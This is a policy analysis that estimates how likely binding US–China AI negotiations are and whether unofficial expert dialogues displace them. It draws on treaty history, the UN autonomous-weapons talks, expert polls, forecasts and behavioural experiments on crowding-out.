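| AI in nuclear command | About 10% | Beijing would want the other nuclear powers included |
| Biological misuse | 5–10% | Beijing prefers to negotiate at the UN |
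| Testing before release | About 3% | Foreigners would see the results |
| Wider military AI | Below 3% | The Chinese military wants faster decisions |
| Limits on training | About 1% | Inspection, and the suspicion of containment |

Incident warnings come first because Beijing already has much of the domestic system they would need, and because a state-linked account has argued that the channel must not remain a verbal promise. China has also accepted this kind of duty before, in a 2009 agreement with Russia under which each country warns the other of ballistic missile launches.

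China made a commitment on nuclear command in Lima and could write it into a treaty without revealing anything. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and would look for agreed red lines. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, most likely a US pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China has sought that pledge for decades, and American governments have always refused it.

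Biological misuse is the one subject on which Beijing has long asked for more binding rules than Washington has. It supports a protocol to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States rejected in 2001. But Beijing wants a worldwide negotiation and might see a two-country deal as a poor substitute. On testing before release, Chinese regulators already assess many public models. Beijing would probably go no further than Cai's offer to exchange testing methods, and that exchange doesn't need a treaty.

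China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it would support a protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Kitsch Liao, in VOA, says that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies. On 25 November, Wang Yi and the Dutch foreign minister endorsed multilateral governance of military AI with a role for the UN, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. Beijing therefore still seems to prefer discussing military AI in a large forum.

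Limits on training would require the kind of inspection Beijing is least likely to allow, and Chinese officials have so far heard such limits proposed mainly by Americans who also want to keep China behind. An equal limit on both countries, with checks that don't expose a model's weights, would be a fairer test of Beijing's attitude, but neither government has proposed one.

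## What do past agreements and expert judgement say about the odds?

The United States and China have never signed a bilateral agreement that legally limits either side's weapons. But they have signed binding agreements on research, nuclear energy, safety at sea and trade, so neither government rejects binding commitments to the other on principle. This history gives a rough base rate (how often something has happened in comparable cases) for checking the estimates for Washington and Beijing. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, Jay Kimmel's poll of former officials and a forecasting question on an AI treaty give further evidence. Nearly all of this evidence points to a low chance of binding talks, though the chance varies a good deal by subject.

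### The main agreements since 1979

The United States and China established full diplomatic relations in January 1979. The table lists their main agreements on security and technology since then, along with the 2020 trade deal. It leaves out lesser agreements on matters such as customs and criminal evidence.

| Agreement | Binding or political | What it asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
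| Science and technology, 1979 | Binding | Joint research | Lapsed in August 2024; extended that December, for basic research only |
| Nuclear energy, 1985, with a successor in 2015 | Binding | Peaceful use of American nuclear technology | Still in force, but American exports could not start until 1998 |
| Military safety at sea, 1998 | Binding | Regular meetings | Still in force, with interruptions when relations were bad |
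| Missile targeting, 1998 | Political | Not aiming nuclear missiles at each other | Neither side can check it |
| Two military memoranda, 2014 | Political | Notice of major activities and safe conduct at sea and in the air | Risky encounters rose sharply from 2021 |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Political | No state support for stealing trade secrets | Faded within about three years |
| Trade deal, 2020 | Binding | Large Chinese purchases of American exports, among other things | China missed the purchase target by a wide margin |

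Legal force made less difference to these outcomes than one might expect. In the 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Trade figures made this easy to check. The economist Chad Bown calculated that China bought about 58% of the total it had promised and none of the extra $200 billion, though the pandemic was partly to blame. The deal allowed a dissatisfied government to retaliate, and the other side's only remedy was to withdraw. Joe Biden's officials complained about the shortfall but never used the retaliation clause.

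The 2015 US–China commitment on hacking followed a threat of sanctions. Barack Obama authorised sanctions over hacking in April 2015, and in late August officials told reporters they were preparing some against Chinese companies. Within days Beijing sent a senior security official to Washington, and the two presidents announced the commitment on 25 September. The security company FireEye later found that break-ins by China-based groups fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, but the drop began about a year before the commitment. By late 2018 a senior National Security Agency official had said publicly that China had broken it. For AI, the episode suggests that a credible threat can produce a commitment from Beijing within weeks, but that the commitment may not last long after the threat fades.

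The military agreements have reduced danger only while the two governments were on reasonable terms. In 2001, three years after the agreement on safety at sea, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died and China held the American crew for 11 days. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole previous decade, even though the 2014 memoranda covered this behaviour. It reported fewer after the Woodside summit that November, probably more because relations had improved than because of the memoranda.

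The science agreement is the most relevant to AI. Biden's officials let it lapse while they negotiated new terms. The version signed in December 2024 covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, a category that, for Washington, includes AI. So the oldest binding technology agreement between the two countries survived partly because it excludes AI.

Verification on Chinese soil has some precedent. In 2004 the two governments exchanged letters that let American officials visit Chinese companies and check how they were using sensitive American goods. Beijing often delayed the visits, but it allowed more after Washington threatened in October 2022 to blacklist companies it couldn't check. But the letters are not a treaty, and a machine tool bought from an American supplier is much less sensitive than a Chinese laboratory's own model.

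The trade deal is some evidence that binding AI negotiations are available, because Trump himself signed it. He accepted a binding text with Beijing, without a vote in Congress, when he wanted something China could provide. But reaching the deal took nearly two years of tariffs, and in his second term he has mostly announced agreements with China in fact sheets.

In nearly 48 years the two countries have signed five of the table's binding texts (counting the nuclear energy agreement twice), or about one every ten years. As a crude estimate, that gives roughly a 10% chance in any given year of a new binding agreement on some practical subject, of which AI would be only one. The record contains no binding limits on weapons, but that doesn't make the probability zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which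 gives a similarly crude estimate of 1 in 50, or 2% a year.

Both figures are rough. Governments sometimes negotiate and fail, so talks are more common than agreements. The list is also incomplete, and a longer one would raise the 10% figure. AI now gets far more of the two presidents' attention than science cooperation ever did, which could make its chances better than an average subject's. But the two countries also compete harder over AI than over any other technology, which should lower its chances.

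### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The United States and China both belong to a forum that is formally discussing binding rules on one use of AI, autonomous weapons. The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states add protocols to ban or restrict particular weapons. In 1995 they agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers (WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, 2026), and the United States and China have both joined that protocol. It is the best precedent for a binding limit on a new weapon that both countries accept, but armies had little use for blinding lasers, and the protocol has no inspections.

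For more than a decade, the members have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, most governments wanted to open treaty negotiations. Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to block them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but few governments supported the idea. The conference agreed only to ten days of further discussion in 2022.

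From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had a more definite mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. Delegates could therefore write much of what a treaty would contain without agreeing to have one. These were official talks, but not binding negotiations.

The United States holds that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, so guidelines would be enough. A senior diplomat told Reuters that this position hardened during 2026. Washington formally asked at least six countries to support its view of the draft text, according to Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). One diplomat took the lobbying as a sign that the Americans wanted consensus, which may be right, but they wanted it on guidelines.

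In October 2025 China told the UN that it supports negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". Governments should first agree on what counts as such a weapon and what the rules would cover, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). China had used nearly the same wording a year earlier. Human Rights Watch counted it among 40 countries calling for new law in 2021, but "on use only", which would leave China free to develop and stockpile the weapons. China thus supports a treaty in principle but reserves the right to decide when the time has come. Experts have failed for years to agree on definitions, so China could hold this position for a long time without accepting binding limits.

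The votes in the UN General Assembly show the same difference. Its resolutions on this subject create no legal duties, so a state gives up little by voting in favour, and a vote against is more telling. In November 2023 the First Committee, where the Assembly debates disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. China was one of eight states that abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), and the United States voted in favour. A year later 161 states supported a second resolution and three (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) opposed it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

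By December 2025, under Trump, the United States had joined the opponents. The Assembly adopted that year's resolution by 164 votes to 6, with China among seven abstainers, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States voted against it even though it called only for CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

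On the same day, the United States voted against two other AI texts, neither of which China opposed. One convened informal meetings on military AI and passed by 167 votes to 5. The other demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons and passed by 118 to 9. Biden had agreed with Xi on much the same principle in the Lima affirmation, but the UN text covered communications systems as well as the decision to launch, and Britain, France and Russia also voted against it. Washington may reject at the UN a promise it would make to Beijing alone, so the votes are weaker evidence about a two-country agreement than they first appear.

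### The November 2026 review conference

The experts' chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In October, 163 states voted in the First Committee to negotiate an instrument. About 100 countries favoured binding rules when the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. WGCU reported that Washington had proposed a five-year timetable for drafting non-binding guidelines.

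The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years to develop it and will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

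According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both views are fair. The new mandate is stronger than the ten days granted in 2021, and it allows for a treaty. But any member can block consensus again in 2028, and the next two years of talks don't commit anyone to writing a binding text.

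The Geneva conference was close to a direct test of whether binding negotiations on military AI are available. About 100 governments offered to negotiate binding rules with Washington, and it declined. Beijing supports such negotiations in principle but has not said the time has come for them. The Shenzhen summit took place on the fourth day of the conference, and the next day Scott Bessent announced the understanding about humans in military decisions. The United States still opposed binding rules on that subject in Geneva.

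The test is weaker evidence about subjects other than weapons. Both countries have the most to lose from legal limits on weapons, Trump distrusts UN bodies, and Russia would probably have blocked a treaty mandate whatever the Americans did. None of this applies to a binding agreement between the US and China to report AI accidents.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did. The United States and China both stayed out of the landmine convention. WGCU notes that Washington nonetheless stopped deploying landmines over time and cut its stockpile, so a treaty can influence countries that never join. But a treaty negotiated without them would not put Washington and Beijing in binding talks with each other.

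Both governments have also declined to join a non-binding declaration on military AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes the American refusal to a desire to deploy military AI freely and a reluctance to write rules with China in UN forums. If even a non-binding declaration is unacceptable, part of the objection is to the content, and better drafting or a weaker legal form won't remove it.

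### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel's poll, published before the September summit, covers a wider range of subjects. The seven former officials in it had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. They scored each of twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and again for importance in reducing serious risks. They saw better than even odds of a productive dialogue only on nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software.

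Kimmel asked the same questions of six people who work on unofficial dialogues about AI safety. They were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

Kimmel found the former officials through his career as a diplomat, and the other group through contacts and referrals. His colleagues may share his experience of talks that collapsed. No Chinese official took part. Only seven people gave scores, so small differences between topics may mean nothing. If one person changes a score from 2 to 4, the average shifts by nearly 0.3 points, enough to move a borderline topic past the middle of the scale.

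A dialogue would normally have to be productive before it could lead to binding talks, so the ratings are a rough ceiling on the chance of such talks. If one in ten productive dialogues led to binding talks, a topic with a 50% chance of productive dialogue would have a 5% chance of binding talks. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, but the history of US–China dialogue gives little reason to choose a much higher figure.

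If the participants in unofficial dialogue are right that governments could make progress on most topics, binding talks are probably more available than the former officials think, and unofficial meetings have more to displace. The risk of displacement is lower if the more sceptical former officials are right. Each group has a reason to lean the way it does, since people rarely spend years on meetings they expect to lead nowhere, and diplomats remember the talks that failed. The former officials' view deserves somewhat more weight on this question because they have seen how their own government decides whether to negotiate.

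### Other experts and the forecasters

Kimmel, the researchers who drafted the treaty on superintelligence, and Chris McGuire want very different things from the talks, but all of them doubt that the two governments will go much further for now. Their agreement is some evidence that they are right, because the researchers would have liked to conclude otherwise. But all of them follow the same news and talk to many of the same officials, so it is weaker evidence than several independent judgements would be.

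Metaculus forecasters are a little more hopeful, putting the chance of a treaty at 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. That works out to roughly 4% a year for about four years and then only about 2% a year, so they seem to think the next few years offer the best chance.

Some negotiations fail to produce a treaty, so binding talks must be more likely than a treaty. If half of all binding talks produced a treaty that both countries joined, the forecast's 16% chance of a treaty by 2030 would imply a 32% chance of talks in that period, or about 9% a year. This is the most optimistic evidence available, but few people contributed to the forecast, and a worldwide treaty with weak monitoring might satisfy the question without any bilateral US–China talks.

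### A range for p

The earlier estimates gave each government's chance of entering binding talks within a year, assuming the other was ready. Availability, or p, is the product of the two chances if the governments' attitudes are unrelated, and the smaller of the two if they always move together. It is probably between these values, because a serious AI accident or a bargain between Trump and Xi would change both governments' attitudes.

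| Topic | Washington | Beijing | If unrelated | If always together | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | 15% | 20% | 3% | 15% | 3–8% |
| AI in nuclear command | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1–4% |
| Biological misuse | 5% | 7.5% | 0.4% | 5% | 0.5–2% |
| Wider military AI | Below 5% | Below 3% | Below 0.2% | Below 3% | Below 1% |
| Limits on training | 1.5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1% | Below 0.5% |

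The columns for Washington and Beijing use the middle of each earlier range. The odds for each topic can't just be added, because two governments ready to bind themselves on nuclear command would probably be ready to do so on incident warnings too. Allowing for that overlap, the chance that both would enter binding talks on at least one AI subject in the next year is about 3 to 10%, and 5% is a reasonable single figure. Incident warnings account for most of that chance.

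The range rests mainly on judgements about each government's statements, staffing and domestic politics. It fits the historical record, since a 10% yearly chance of a binding agreement on any practical subject leaves only a few percentage points for AI. For limits on training, the record implies about 2%, but the estimate here is lower because neither government has done much to prepare for them. The Geneva talks are the main reason for the low figure on military AI. Kimmel's poll supports treating nuclear risk as one of the better prospects but adds little about the size of p. The Metaculus forecast is the main reason to keep the upper end near 10%. Both the record and the forecast come from a world with unofficial dialogue, so if the dialogues have already been displacing talks, the true p, which assumes no such dialogue, is higher than this evidence suggests.

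## Would the two governments have negotiated if there had been no unofficial dialogues?

The two governments probably would not have negotiated, although nobody can prove it. American and Chinese experts were discussing AI before their governments were, so there is no earlier period without unofficial dialogue to compare with the present. The closest comparison is with nuclear weapons. Washington ended a long unofficial dialogue on them in 2020, partly because Beijing would not move to official talks, and Beijing held no official talks on them for more than three years afterwards. But that dialogue also gives some support to the worry that unofficial talks displace official ones, because the Chinese side came to say that official talks were unnecessary while the unofficial ones were going well.

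### What displacement would look like

A government that refuses binding talks may have reasons unrelated to the unofficial dialogues, such as wanting to catch up in AI first, and would refuse even if the dialogues had never taken place. Or it may be undecided, and refuse because it thinks the expert meetings provide enough contact for now. Outside observers cannot tell which of these explains a refusal.

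Researchers usually answer this kind of question by comparing periods or countries with and without the suspected cause. Neither comparison is possible for AI, because the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings began about five years before officials met in Geneva and there is no second pair of AI superpowers. The remaining evidence is how the governments made their decisions. Signs of displacement might include an official citing expert meetings as a reason not to open talks, or a ministry dropping an item from an official agenda because experts were already handling it or sending the people it needed for a negotiation to workshops instead.

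Finding no such signs would prove little, because governments seldom explain why they did not open negotiations. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out 20% confident that dialogue has displaced talks. If it has, a visible sign might turn up 30% of the time, and if it hasn't, a misleading one might turn up 5% of the time. Finding no sign would then lower their confidence to about 16%, while finding one would raise it to 60%.

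The first-hand accounts of the AI dialogues by Brookings, Vincent and Geopolitechs describe none of these signs, but all three depend on people who take part in the meetings and have little reason to look for harm. The two governments' stated objections are more useful evidence. Washington worries about losing its lead, and Beijing about containment and the role of the UN. Neither has publicly argued that experts are already handling the issue.

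The AI dialogues don't seem to have taken negotiators away from government either. Shanahan joined the military AI dialogue just after he retired from the Pentagon, and the anonymous former official whom Vincent interviewed had also left government before joining. Their team met Pentagon officials before its 2024 session in Thailand and planned to do so again afterwards, which would have taken up a few hours of those officials' time.

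### The nuclear dialogue that Washington stopped

The China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue was a Track 1.5 series that began in 2004 and usually met twice a year. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for nearly all of it, and one of its main purposes was to prepare official nuclear talks, which the United States wanted and China did not. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) reviewed the whole series in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*. Santoro helped organise the dialogue, and Gromoll, a retired State Department official, attended many rounds.

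The reasons senior Chinese figures initially gave for refusing official talks were unrelated to the unofficial dialogue. They expected the Americans to press them to reveal more about their forces. They did not want nuclear weapons to dominate the relationship, as they had dominated US–Soviet relations, and they saw no sense in discussing stability between such unequal arsenals. After many American requests, the Chinese side added that official talks were unnecessary because a regular and successful Track 1.5 dialogue already existed. At the dialogue's 2015 round, according to Pacific Forum, the American organiser, Chinese participants again said that conditions were not ripe and asked instead for deeper unofficial discussion and better use of existing official channels.

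This is very close to the first sign of displacement. Santoro and Gromoll had no motive to invent it, since it reflects badly on a dialogue they valued. But Beijing had refused for years on other grounds before it used this argument, so the dialogue can't have caused the original refusal and at most made it easier for Beijing to keep refusing.

A dispute in 2010 suggests how that could work. Washington offered Beijing a detailed briefing on its new nuclear policy review, but only through official channels. Beijing declined. Santoro and Gromoll think it was confident of getting the information elsewhere. If so, unofficial contact may have made an official meeting less valuable, as people worried about displacement would expect. However, the United States publishes most of this material, and Chinese analysts could have read the review without meeting anyone.

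American officials repeatedly told the Chinese side that Track 1.5 dialogue could not replace official talks, and that it might end if China kept refusing them. A State Department spokesperson made a similar point in 2024, saying that formal negotiations need people who can speak with authority on closely held matters, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years*. If the nuclear dialogue displaced official talks, it did so by affecting Beijing's choices.

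The Pentagon agency carried out Washington's threat and ended the sessions in March 2020, after the Chinese side had failed to host the Beijing rounds in 2018 and 2019 and had begun sending more junior people to Hawaii. The Cipher Brief's *What the Chinese Think They Know About US Nuclear Strategy* adds a second motive, the Trump administration's frustration that China would not join arms control talks with Russia and the United States.

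| Period | Unofficial nuclear dialogue | Official nuclear talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2019 | Usually two rounds a year | None sustained |
| 2020 to early 2024 | On hold, apart from a few workshops and online meetings | One round, in November 2023 |
| From March 2024 | Running again | Stalled by June 2024; Beijing put off further talks in July |

Most of Beijing's reluctance to negotiate must have had causes other than the dialogue. After the dialogue ended, Beijing waited three years and eight months, held one official round and let the talks lapse. If the dialogue had been holding back a government that was otherwise willing to negotiate, ending it should have led to negotiations.

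The test is imperfect because the pandemic stopped most travel, relations were getting worse, and China was building up its arsenal. The order of events in the table is also consistent with displacement. The only official round took place while the main unofficial dialogue was on hold, and official talks had stalled within three months of the experts' return, as The Express Tribune reported that June. But the November round came in the same month as the Woodside summit, which gave both governments a reason to show progress, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan when it put off the next round.

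### The gap in official AI talks

The unofficial meetings between AI experts never stopped, so there is no interruption to study. They began before the official talks in Geneva, continued through the 28 months without any, and were still running when Bessent and He Lifeng met in September 2026.

Unofficial dialogue was present the whole time, so its existence alone can't explain why official talks began, lapsed and began again. This rules out the simplest version of the worry, that governments stay silent for as long as experts talk. It is much weaker evidence about binding talks, which the governments did not hold in any of these periods. A critic could also argue that the amount of dialogue mattered, and that frequent unofficial meetings made the long gap in official talks easier to accept.

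The people closest to events give other reasons for the gap. According to Geopolitechs, many Americans left Geneva dissatisfied because they thought the Chinese delegation had not seriously engaged with the risks of the most advanced models. Ryan Hass of Brookings blames the failure there on poor diplomatic preparation. A few months after Geneva, the United States gathered a network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. Donald Trump then returned to office, the officials who had run the channel left, and the new White House showed little interest in reviving it. Its AI negotiations with Beijing centred on chips and computing power.

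Any of these causes could have operated without the unofficial dialogues. Geopolitechs describes irritation under Biden and indifference under Trump, whereas a government happy to leave AI to the experts would presumably have sounded satisfied. Indifference is harder to interpret, since an administration with little interest in a subject might be glad that someone else was dealing with it, but no published remark shows that Trump's officials saw the dialogues this way.

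Geopolitechs suggests that the restart happened mainly because Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find software flaws and quickly turn them into working attacks, alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026. American officials could also see that Chinese models were perhaps only months behind. If the United States began reviewing such models before release, its companies would slow down, and it would want China to do the same. On 24 April a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda for the Beijing summit. The writer of Geopolitechs takes part in unofficial dialogues and would have had some reason to credit them, so his emphasis on an outside shock carries some weight.

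This evidence doesn't establish a value for d, the share of available binding talks that dialogue prevents, but it suggests a low one. About 10% is a reasonable guess, which allows for the Chinese argument in the nuclear case and for officials who never gave their reasons. If binding talks have a 5% chance of being available in a given year, dialogue that displaces 10% of them would lower the chance of binding talks by half a percentage point a year. To make up for that, dialogue would have to create binding talks in only about one in 190 of the years when none were available.

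### What the experts may have prepared

Supporters such as Founders Pledge say that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped both sides reach a common understanding of terms such as "autonomy", and that this may influence official talks. Experts in the nuclear dialogue needed four or five years to sort out basic concepts such as "deterrence", which Chinese participants heard as a word for blackmail, and "strategic stability", which they heard as a possible American plan to stop China's rise. Agreed AI terms could save official negotiators some of that time, but only if their governments decide to negotiate. The nuclear experts' better understanding didn't persuade Beijing to start negotiating.

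The military AI dialogue has gone further into practical detail. Around 2020 its participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They did not discover that the two sides meant different things by "autonomous weapon" until each wrote its definition down. Later they drafted standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents, so that a country could show it had found the cause of an accident and would not return a faulty weapon to service before fixing it.

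They also ran exercises with invented countries. In one, a weapon's algorithm fails, causing it to hit a foreign aircraft and kill the pilot, and the country responsible has to convince the other that it did not intend to attack. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe the explanation without prior work on safety standards and openness about the technology. The former official Vincent interviewed says this persuaded the Chinese participants that broad principles were not enough. Negotiators of a treaty on military AI would have to solve the same kind of problem, but the two governments have not adopted the experts' standards in any published agreement.

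The same former official said that without Track II, AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of the 2023 Biden–Xi summit. In the official's account, the experts made officials on both sides comfortable enough with a complicated subject to recommend it to their leaders. That is plausible, but AI could easily have reached the agenda without the experts, since ChatGPT had been public for a year and both governments had joined the Bletchley Declaration earlier the same month. The leaders also agreed only to hold talks, which falls well short of negotiating a treaty.

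The 2024 affirmation that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons is a more promising candidate because it is an actual commitment. Six months before the two presidents made it, Shanahan told Vincent that AI in nuclear command was one of the subjects on which he wanted unofficial dialogues to inform official talks. Experts were already discussing the subject, then, but the Pentagon had adopted the same principle for its own forces in 2022, so the idea may have reached the governments by another route. When Hass and Edelman looked back in July 2026 on seven years of the Brookings dialogue, they did not claim credit for the affirmation.

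The incident channel that the two governments promised in September 2026 also matches what was discussed in the unofficial meetings. According to Geopolitechs, American experts had been urging their Chinese counterparts to build early-warning systems and share information about incidents across borders. The official proposal came within months of that account. But nuclear accident reporting is an obvious model for such a channel, so Treasury officials may have needed no prompting.

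The most specific case of experts bringing officials into contact does not involve AI. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker who worked at the Pentagon at the time told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised this fear through unofficial dialogues. The warning reached senior American defence officials, who used the official military telephone link to tell their counterparts that no attack was coming. If this is right, unofficial contact led directly to an official call. But the account comes from one unnamed source, and a phone call in a crisis is much easier to arrange than a treaty negotiation.

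Nearly everyone who reports these successes has a stake in them. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Brookings dialogue, €115,000 to a session on AI and biological risks, and $200,000 to nuclear dialogues that Pacific Forum helped run. The participants Vincent interviewed were explaining why their own work was worthwhile. Founders Pledge admits that self-promotion makes some historical claims hard to evaluate, including those made for Pugwash, the Cold War scientists' meetings. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, was franker about his own field. He asked whether the nuclear dialogues had moved the governments closer to official talks or had been mere talking shops, and concluded that the question was "most certainly unanswerable".

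His and Gromoll's account of failure deserves more weight than most claims of success, because they had reason to prefer reporting success. After Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had a friendly meeting at Sunnylands, California, in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would advise Beijing to accept official nuclear talks, and the organisers were ready to draft an agenda. Beijing still refused. One Chinese participant later said that the government "was not listening to us". If the dialogue had given sustained official talks a 10% chance of starting each year, there would have been only about a one-in-five chance of 15 years passing without them. The annual chance was probably below 10%, and lower still for binding talks.

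### Böhmelt's study of mediation

In *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, Böhmelt (2010) used statistics from many conflicts to compare official mediation, by states or international organisations, with unofficial mediation, by private individuals or non-governmental groups. He found that official mediation tends to be the most effective, because official mediators have more leverage and resources. He also found that official and unofficial efforts together can achieve more than either does alone.

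Founders Pledge reports that adding unofficial mediation to official mediation improves success by a factor of 1.2. If the factor applies to the success rate, and official mediation alone succeeds in 40% of cases, adding unofficial mediation would raise the rate to 48%. If it applies to the odds of success, the rate would rise to about 44%.

Mediators don't choose conflicts at random, so Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model, which first estimates which conflicts attract mediation and then adjusts the estimated effects for that. But a second kind of selection can remain, because private groups may join official mediators mainly where a settlement already looks likely.

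Suppose official mediators succeed in 70% of easy conflicts and 30% of hard ones, and there are 100 of each. Private groups join them in 60 of the easy conflicts and 40 of the hard ones, but do not change the outcome of any. Mediation then succeeds in 54 of the 100 conflicts the private groups joined and 46 of the 100 they did not, so the groups appear to raise the success rate by a factor of nearly 1.2. Founders Pledge calls the evidence weak for this sort of reason.

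The study also covers only disputes in which a mediator had already stepped in, so it can't show whether unofficial contact makes two governments more or less likely to start negotiating. Nobody mediates between Washington and Beijing on AI. At best, it is evidence that binding talks, once under way, would go better with experts in support. If the factor of 1.2 did apply to the value of such talks, dialogue could displace up to a sixth of them, and create none, without reducing their total value, because the remaining five-sixths would each be worth 1.2 times as much.

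## Can unofficial dialogue delay talks that are not yet on offer?

Unofficial dialogue can in principle delay talks that are not yet on offer, although the break-even formula would show no loss while no talks are available. Governments that refuse to negotiate today may change their minds later, partly because voters, legislators and their own officials press them to. If expert meetings persuade those people that somebody is already dealing with the danger, they may press less, and the governments may take longer to change their minds or never do so. Experiments in other fields show that weak measures can have this effect, but those findings apply better to non-binding official talks than to meetings of experts.

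### A lower yearly chance

Suppose, again only for illustration, that neither government would enter binding talks today, and that each year there is a 10% chance that both become willing. The chance that they become willing within five years is then 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If dialogue relieves enough pressure to lower the yearly chance to 8%, the five-year chance falls to 34%. Dialogue would reduce the chance by seven percentage points, even though talks were not available at the start.

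Most of the loss is delay. The average wait for talks grows from 10 years to 12.5, but the chance that they start within 30 years falls only from 96% to 92%. People who think that advanced AI will be hard to control within a decade will care much more about the extra two and a half years than people who expect slow progress.

A fall from 10% to 8% would also be a large effect for expert meetings. Governments often become willing to negotiate after a shock, such as an accident, a frightening new capability or a change of leader, and dialogue does little to reduce the alarm these cause. If shocks account for seven of the ten percentage points and slowly building pressure for the other three, dialogue would have to remove two-thirds of that pressure to bring the yearly chance down to 8%. If it removed a tenth of the pressure, the five-year chance would fall only from 41% to 40%. Dialogue might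 also prevent some accidents that would have scared governments into negotiating, but few people would count that as a harm.

There does seem to be some public pressure for unofficial dialogue to relieve. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa, in which respondents compared ways of regulating AI. On average they preferred international rules to national ones and safety to innovation. People who saw AI as a high risk were also more likely to want regulation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that experts' public statements matter. A reassuring statement might lower the demand for rules, while a joint warning from American and Chinese scientists, like those from the first IDAIS meetings, might raise it. Guest and colleagues recommend that organisers consider publishing a summary after each meeting, partly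 because it would show each country that experts in the other are worried too.

### The carbon tax experiments

The best-known evidence that a weak measure can undermine a stronger one comes from climate policy. In 2019, behavioural scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham published six experiments on two policies, a carbon tax of $40 per ton and a default, or "nudge", that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The default would cut emissions much less than the tax but cost people almost nothing.

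In the first experiment, 201 Americans recruited online read about both policies and imagined themselves as policymakers. Some could choose only whether to introduce the tax. The others could introduce the tax, the default, both or neither, so they could have the default without giving up the tax. Even so, support for the tax was 70% among those offered only the tax and 55% among those offered both policies.

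| Experiment | Support for the tax alone, or when asked about it first | Support when the default was also available, or came first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Green energy default, with the tax described as costly | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement savings default, with the same tax | 44% | 44% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment, no further information | 70% | 60% |

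The retirement savings result rules out a simple dislike of doing two things at once as the explanation, because people became less keen on the carbon tax only when the easy measure addressed the same problem. The policy school graduates are the closest match to diplomats, since just over half of them had held jobs that influenced public policy. Hearing about the tax first did not reduce support for the default.

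Some of the results are weaker. In a repeat of the first experiment with 800 people, support for the tax fell by about eight points under both descriptions of its cost, but chance could explain either drop. The ten-point drop in the final experiment was also on the edge of what chance could produce.

That final experiment showed two ways to remove the effect. The researchers told one group that the green default would do little about total emissions, and 72% supported the tax. They told another group that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, and 73% supported it. Support for the default stayed at around 80% in both groups. People could therefore support both the default and the tax if they knew how little the default would do or thought the tax would be less painful.

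Companies can produce a similar effect by regulating themselves. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra said that firms may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves and that costly rules are unnecessary.

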